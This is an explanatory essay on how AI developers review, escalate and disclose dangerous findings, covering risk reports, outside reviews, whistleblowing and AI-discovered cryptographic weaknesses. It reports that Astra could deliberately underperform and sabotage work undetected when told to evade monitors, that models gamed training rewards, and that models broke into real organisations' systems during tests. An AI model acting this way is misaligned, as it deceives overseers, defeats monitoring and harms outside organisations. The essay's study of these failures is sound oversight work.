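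Before releasing Astra, OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, and they decided that they were. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later revised the system card to stress that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

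OpenAI also limited who could use the most dangerous abilities. At first it gave full access only to a small group of testers, which, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government. In one test of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under ordinary access, compared with 92% under OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in the monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. In normal tests, Astra respected safety limits more often than its predecessor. But OpenAI was monitoring the model partly by reading its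 reasoning, which had become a less dependable guide to what the model was doing.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios saw this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Their rules also differed, since OpenAI had promised to halt at a Critical threshold in cybersecurity, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

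OpenAI never used its rivals clause for Astra. It didn't need to, because it had judged its safeguards sufficient, and the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

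## Who inside a company reviews a dangerous finding and who decides

OpenAI's leaders judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough. At Anthropic, two executives would have made that judgement. Safety staff test the models, write the assessments and give advice. The people who decide are usually also responsible for the company's revenue, and directors can intervene afterwards. Anthropic publishes enough of its procedure for outsiders to understand most of the steps in handling a finding. OpenAI publishes an outline, and Google DeepMind publishes little more than the names of its committees.

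### Before a finding reaches the managers

Someone first has to notice that an odd result matters and pass it on, a step the published procedures barely cover. In 2026, Anthropic had automated monitors that flagged training tasks a model could pass by cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By that spring, staff were producing tasks faster than the company could check them, and the wrongly dismissed flags resulted from reviewers' mistakes, not suppression by executives. OpenAI had also lost track of early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

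A rule on what staff must escalate, and to whom, would make such failures less likely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic in August 2026 for its internal rules on when incidents must go to leadership, affected parties and the government. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered.

### How Anthropic decides

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds that a model in use inside the company can sabotage work without its monitors noticing. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts would assess the danger and write it up in a risk report. Other staff would then check the report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

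Anthropic's internal critics have sometimes had real influence. For the 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the stress-testing team and METR saw evidence that was not in the report, and their criticism led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats. Both endorsed the overall conclusion but doubted some of the arguments for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude. A model can catch errors in a 186-page argument, but its judgment on whether models like itself are dangerous is questionable, so the human critics matter more.

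The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if they disagree. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for information only at this stage. The board can still replace the chief executive, and the Trust elects directors, but they would be undoing a decision already made.

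When marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. In the sabotage example, the two executives could continue on their own authority if they judged the danger low, but they would need approval if they judged it high and argued that rivals' models were just as dangerous. Requiring approval here is sensible, because a company under pressure will find the argument about rivals very convenient. But the requirement also gives the executives a reason to conclude that the danger is low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar problem with the policy's earlier versions. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

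The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives complaints that someone has broken the rules. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from McCandlish in October 2024. A senior scientist understands the models and can get things done quickly, but a co-founder who owns part of the company has the kind of conflict of interest that the policy forbids in outside reviewers.

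Staff may start using a new model internally between two risk reports. The next report then has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability, but Version 3.4 contains no such rule.

### Who reads the unredacted report

At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete risk report. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to the full text, but as the company grew, it decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

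These readers are a real but informal check because they can compare the public version with the full one and complain if the cuts change its meaning. Anthropic may redact material to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to give a short reason.

### When outsiders must review the report

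Outside review of a risk report is compulsory in only two situations:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the automated-research threshold, and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.
- The Trust asks for a review, which it has had the power to do since April 2026. The review can be public or private.

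The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the redactions are too heavy. But only Anthropic can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. If its executives are wrong about that, they don't have to get an outside opinion that might correct them unless the Trust asks for one.

The Trust did not ask for a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The full report included an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz said the Trust should request a review next time, though he praised the company for disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

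Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic consults the board on the choice of reviewer, and the Trust must approve it.

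In a compulsory review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic may redact only what the law requires or what it needs to remove to protect its legal rights, and the reviewers judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The executives have already decided by the time of the review, so it can embarrass them or influence their next decision but can't delay this one. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may require this later.

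METR has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep using or selling the model.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential information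 from this review, but METR could disclose any redactions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact a related study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public can't check the reasoning behind them, and the evidence was ambiguous enough that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

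### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety staff assess a model and write one report on its abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders, reviews both reports and advises on whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts or rejects the advice and decides whether to release the model.

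The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how this process works, demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee can also stop a release, which gives OpenAI a stronger formal check on its executives than Anthropic has when executives simply conclude that a risk is low. But the committee depends on the executives for information, and OpenAI hasn't published what they must report or how soon.

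In 2022, OpenAI's independent directors had the legal authority they needed, but they could not use it on decisions they didn't know about. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. By Hagey's account, the independent directors learned about the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

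OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, except for highly sensitive information. The public usually learns from the system card whether the company thinks a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI hasn't said how the group's members voted in any specific case, or whether leadership has ever rejected their advice.

### Google DeepMind's councils

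Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against the company's principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable AI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said these two councils, or a compliance council at Google, would review and approve its response when a model reached a warning level. Under the current framework, the appropriate governance body must find the safety case adequate before release.

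Giving the decision to a council instead of one or two executives could make it harder for a single person to force a model's release. That depends on who sits on the council, how it votes and whether Google's management can overrule it. Google DeepMind has published too little about these points for outsiders to judge. It also hasn't explained how it chooses the appropriate council or what happens if two councils disagree.

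| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the danger | Internal experts | Safety staff | Safety staff, with few public details |
| Advises | Internal critics, often outsiders too | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Learns of the decision | Board, Trust and staff | Board committee; staff can ask for a summary | Not published |
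| Can stop the model | The board; also the Trust, if marginal risk carries the argument | Board and its committee | Presumably Google's management |

### What staff can do when managers block a finding

Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the choices must include a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep records and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter, and hears promptly about any proven breach that creates a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

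This process covers only breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks the executives followed every step but still reached a reckless conclusion has no breach to report. They can criticise the draft, complain to colleagues or write to a director, but Anthropic doesn't promise that anyone will reconsider the decision.

OpenAI's exit agreements also used to discourage departing employees from raising the alarm. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that they had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents with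 similar terms that Altman had signed. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses.

Anthropic also included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement obligations in ways that could discourage current or former staff, or job applicants, from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who has signed an agreement with such a clause may say so.

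A former employee who is allowed to criticise the company still has to keep its trade secrets, so they can say publicly that a model is dangerous but probably can't publish the test results. People who want to discredit the warning can then point out that it came without proof.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Employees are protected even if they are wrong, provided they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal,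 the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They don't cover a researcher who takes a finding to METR or a newspaper. They also don't cover engineers who happen to find a danger but have no responsibility for such risks, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them if they report something illegal. Much of what worries safety researchers isn't illegal, which is why 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked in a June 2024 open letter for a broader right to warn the public.

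### How Anthropic handled its own incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the early dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
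| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its test records, finds signs of internet access and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Staff identify three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells its testing partner, Irregular, and contacts the three organisations, two of which it manages to reach |
| 30 July | It publishes its first account |
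| 31 August | It describes what it has paused and changed |
| 9 September | It discloses a fourth incident and revises its explanation |

Anthropic staff found the three cases within a day of starting to look, and the public heard about them six days later. The company could probably have kept quiet for longer, because the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

No internal review had found the incidents before OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. The company generally ran automated checks on only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished. Casar pointed out that the earliest of the three cases had gone undetected for about three months, and he saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would have caught them. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and got no answer.

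The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and a scan of the missing runs found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity tests, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The company's post of 31 August mentions only three incidents of this kind, and it is unclear whether staff knew about the fourth by then.

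Anthropic's staff made the first assessment with Irregular, and both had made mistakes that contributed to the incidents. On 30 July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that description on 9 September. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and had been reckless. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

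The company deserves credit for the correction, since the later account was worse for its product. The correction also shows the drawback of publishing quickly, which the company mentions as a reason its first analysis was limited. I would still prefer that the company publish an early account, as long as it labels the account as provisional and keeps investigating, because organisations whose credentials were stolen can't wait six weeks for a theory of the model's reasoning.

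METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. Its investigators could see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. By then Anthropic had lifted most of its restrictions. It had paused internal cybersecurity tests briefly and outside tests of unreleased models for longer, and had stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test were running again with new protections, as was most of the training. Two days later, Casar asked whether the company would hold off on comparable training runs until METR had finished.

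Anthropic's July and August posts don't name the person who ordered the pauses or mention any role for the board or the Trust. The company's policy has no procedure for incidents, so readers can't learn from it who decides either. The August risk report described the company's position as of 15 July, eight days before the search began, so it did not have to include what the search found. Outsiders therefore know almost nothing about who made the decisions, though they know a good deal about how staff investigated the incidents.

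### Whether a review has ever held back a model

Some reviews have taken place under commercial pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

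Anthropic has accepted delays. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after staff saw the model learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. It also flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

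These decisions must have been expensive, and a company that cared only about speed might not have made all of them. But they also benefited Anthropic, because a model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product and better security protects the company's most valuable property. The company's account doesn't show that a formal risk review led to any of these decisions, or that any of them delayed a release.

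Kolter's testimony about the two delays at OpenAI is still the best evidence of a review delaying a model. It describes the only public case of a body outside management holding back a model at one of these three developers. He testified in court, where a false statement could have had legal consequences, but his testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI lost anything by waiting. If the company named the two models and gave their planned and actual release dates, outsiders could at least see how long it waited and what its competitors released in the meantime.

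## When companies publish, report or withhold dangerous knowledge

Holding back a model removes most kinds of danger, but some findings stay dangerous whatever happens to the model. If a model discovers a way to break encryption, the company also has to decide who to tell, and it has five main options.

| Choice | Main argument for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Outsiders can check the result and build defences | Attackers can use it at once |
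| Publish the result without the method | People know they have to prepare | Outsiders can't check it, and attackers learn where to look |
| Tell only those who can fix the problem | They get time before attackers find out | They may be slow, or nobody may be able to fix it |
| Tell a government | It can warn others and coordinate a response | It may want to use the flaw itself |
| Tell no one | Fewer people can leak it | Nobody can prepare, and the company can bury bad news |

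A company can also move between publishing, reporting and withholding a finding, for instance by telling the people who can repair a flaw before it tells everyone else.

A government that learns of a security flaw may have reason to exploit it instead of getting it repaired. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack tool. In May 2017, attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals whose computers lacked Microsoft's repair.

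Companies can misuse secrecy too. A manager who wants to hide an awkward result can call it an information hazard, which is true information that would be dangerous to spread. Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing the result. An outside assessor could judge it by reading the result in confidence, as METR does with some of Anthropic's redacted reports.

### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy helps defenders only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose a company's rivals together have a 5% chance of doing so each month. The chance that the secret survives six months is

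0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

It falls to 0.54 after a year and 0.29 after two. Six months of secrecy is therefore reasonable if defenders can finish their work in that time, but not if they need several years.

The monthly chance that a secret gets out can vary enormously. In 1974 IBM researchers designing what became the Data Encryption Standard knew a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They made their own cipher resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the company had known. At 5% a month, a secret would have had about one chance in 19,000 of lasting those 16 years, so the real rate must have been far lower. Because designers elsewhere didn't know about the method, they built ciphers that it could break, including FEAL, which the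 Japanese company NTT published in 1987.

AI has probably raised the rate at which others rediscover a secret attack. Several companies now have models that can search for such attacks, and each new generation is better at it. Announcing that a weakness exists can raise the rate further, because rivals then know the search is worthwhile. If an announcement doubled the monthly chance of rediscovery to 10%, the secret would have a 53% chance of lasting six months.

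### Four earlier rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did mainly theoretical work on AI safety, announced in November 2018 that its new research would stay private by default. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected publication to help safety. MIRI worried that some of its ideas might help others build more powerful AI. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to consider at every step whether an idea was safe to share. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that this research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of it to tell whether the ideas were bad or had suffered from a lack of criticism.

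OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 it published a paper about the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study the risks on smaller versions, but others were already copying the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy that had cost about $50,000 in computing to train. They reasoned that if they could build one that cheaply, determined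 attackers could too.

Critics called the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and it did bring OpenAI a lot of attention. No wave of misuse followed the full release, which suggests that OpenAI overestimated the model's danger. That doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, because nobody could have known this in February 2019. The following year, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service. This let the company cut off abusive users and gave it a product to sell, so it now had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access.

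Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a London AI company, which published its internal policy on information hazards in July 2022. The policy aimed mainly to keep ideas that might speed up AI development from spreading. It sorted information into secret, private and public, and secret information went only to named individuals. Because Conjecture published the policy, outsiders could at least see how it meant to decide what to share, which they usually can't when a company reviews its findings internally.

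Google DeepMind's stricter rules had more to do with competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince more people before publishing. One of the researchers said DeepMind had blocked a paper that would have made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. Another paper, on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, reportedly stayed unpublished because it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said researchers had to give the affected company a chance to fix the flaws first.

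An embargo on a new training method can slow the race between AI companies a little, which some safety researchers would welcome, but withholding an unflattering comparison only protects the product. The reported procedure covered both, so a researcher whose paper was held back would have had trouble proving why.

### The unilateralist's curse

Gokaslan and Cohen could undo OpenAI's caution by themselves. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, whoever overestimates its benefits the most is most likely to take it, even if all of them mean well.

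Suppose five developers hold the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Five developers who are each fairly reliable are thus very unreliable as a group. The chance that at least one errs is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. These figures assume that the developers err independently. If they all consult the same experts, they will tend to err together, and if they always did, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single developer.

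Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should weigh the others' judgement as well as their own. If publication required three of the five to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%. But to vote, the developers would have to discuss the secret with one another, and they might not know who else had it.

A rule that gave every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If a result was safe and useful, and each of the five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41%. A government that can order developers not to publish adds to the risk, because it may also misjudge the result.

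### Coordinated disclosure and Project Glasswing

For decades, security researchers have used coordinated disclosure for software flaws, telling the maintainers first and the public after the flaw is fixed. Many set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish after it even if the flaw isn't fixed, because some maintainers would otherwise do nothing.

Anthropic applied this practice on an unusual scale in Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. For some flaws it couldn't yet describe publicly, Anthropic published a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents but lets the company prove later what it knew and when.

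Finding the flaws proved easier than getting them fixed. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded repair. The true share may be higher, since a ledger can lag behind repairs. Maintainers may also have had some of the reports for only a few weeks.

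A backlog of this size undermines the deadline. If Anthropic publishes thousands of unrepaired flaws on time, attackers can use them. If it keeps extending the deadline, maintainers have less reason to hurry, and the list of open flaws becomes more valuable to steal. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and a threat of publication doesn't give them more time. Money and finished repairs would probably help more than either a strict or a loose deadline. A developer whose model finds flaws faster than people can repair them could also have it write and test the repairs before sending the reports.

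### The July 2026 attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found on the mathematics of encryption. Earlier flaws had mostly been mistakes programmers made when using encryption.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for new signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos, after about 60 hours of work, found a symmetry in its mathematics that earlier attacks had not used. The symmetry cuts the effective length of a HAWK key in half. For the smallest version, the expected cost of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸:

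2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

An attacker would need about 67 million times less work than the designers intended. Larger keys are still impractical to break. Users could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's compactness was much of its appeal.

The other attack concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects a large share of the world's data. The version Mythos studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, but cryptographers routinely test weakened forms with fewer. Mythos made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and it is impractical even against seven rounds because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, a 32-digit number.

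Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published both papers, along with working code for the HAWK attack and the model's written reasoning about the key step in the AES attack. It also released CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers it had built with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin, so that others can test their models.

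Full publication made sense because nobody used HAWK, and the competition existed to find such weaknesses before a scheme came into use. Outside checking was also valuable, because a company that kept a result like the AES attack to itself could easily be wrong about it. That attack is too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack is easier to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

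Openness did carry a small risk. Anthropic disclosed that each attack had taken roughly $100,000 worth of computing and little human guidance. For the AES attack, the researcher mostly had to insist that the model stop looking for easy results. Anyone with a comparable model could learn from this that such a search was affordable and how to get a model to attempt one when it would otherwise settle for easier results. But a competitor could have guessed as much, and cryptographers needed to know that AI models could now search for attacks on their ciphers.

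### The December 2026 weaknesses in cryptography in use

Four months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a harder case. The companies said that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies also said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

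The public had first heard of this from the NSA, which said on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call that night.

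| | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | A proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher | Cryptography in use |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers; then the US government and industry partners | The US government |
| When the public heard | 28 July, from Anthropic | 2 December, from the NSA; the companies confirmed it on 5 December |
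| What the companies published | Full papers, working code and some of the model's reasoning | That the weaknesses exist and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards |
| What they withheld | Details of some unfinished attacks on other ciphers | The methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms |
| Main reason | To let others check the attacks and build on them | To give people time to replace the affected systems |

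The usual form of coordinated disclosure would not have worked in December. Maintainers can patch a programming mistake, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so people have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Banks, hospitals and makers of cheap connected devices may well take longer. At a 5% monthly chance of rediscovery, the secret would probably last until the two companies finish, but it would be less likely to last until everyone else does.

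Secrecy also protects stored data poorly. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA had warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If a medical record has to stay private for 20 years and an adversary copied it last spring, keeping the method for breaking its encryption secret until 2028 only delays the exposure. This is a strong argument for warning people early, even without details, because each month of delay lets adversaries copy more data that a later upgrade can't protect.

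The warning went badly at first. On the day the NSA called for immediate action, it also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The two messages are compatible, since a weakness can be years from practical use and still justify starting a slow replacement now, but people who can't see the result have to guess how serious it is.

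The companies had left the names of the affected methods out of their statement, but the secrecy began to weaken within days. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most secure connections. His advice was useful to anyone planning an upgrade, but it also gave attackers a rough idea of where to look.

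The discovery has had some outside checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Academic cryptographers can't confirm this. They also can't check the claim that the new standards don't share the weaknesses, which is what matters most to people about to pay for an upgrade.

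The companies could let outsiders check more without revealing the methods. Cryptographers could choose small test keys and ask the companies to break them, which would show roughly how strong the attack is. The companies could also publish a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Google's quantum computing researchers did this in March 2026, when they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curves with fewer resources and did not want to publish the method. Anthropic could also have used hashes, as it did in Glasswing, to fix the dates of its discoveries. Without any dates, outsiders cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate.

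### The reported request to pause the research

Several news organisations have reported that the US government asked the companies to stop looking for more weaknesses. Their accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and differ in detail.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, that private conversations between AI companies and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all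 of them paused.

A Reuters story the next day, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had come to a standstill in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also described rules that the agency was considering:

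- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the request, and it did not respond to Reuters. On 8 December it pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research. Halting one kind of code-breaking research would hardly slow AI as a whole, so the agency's statement and the reports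 could both be true.

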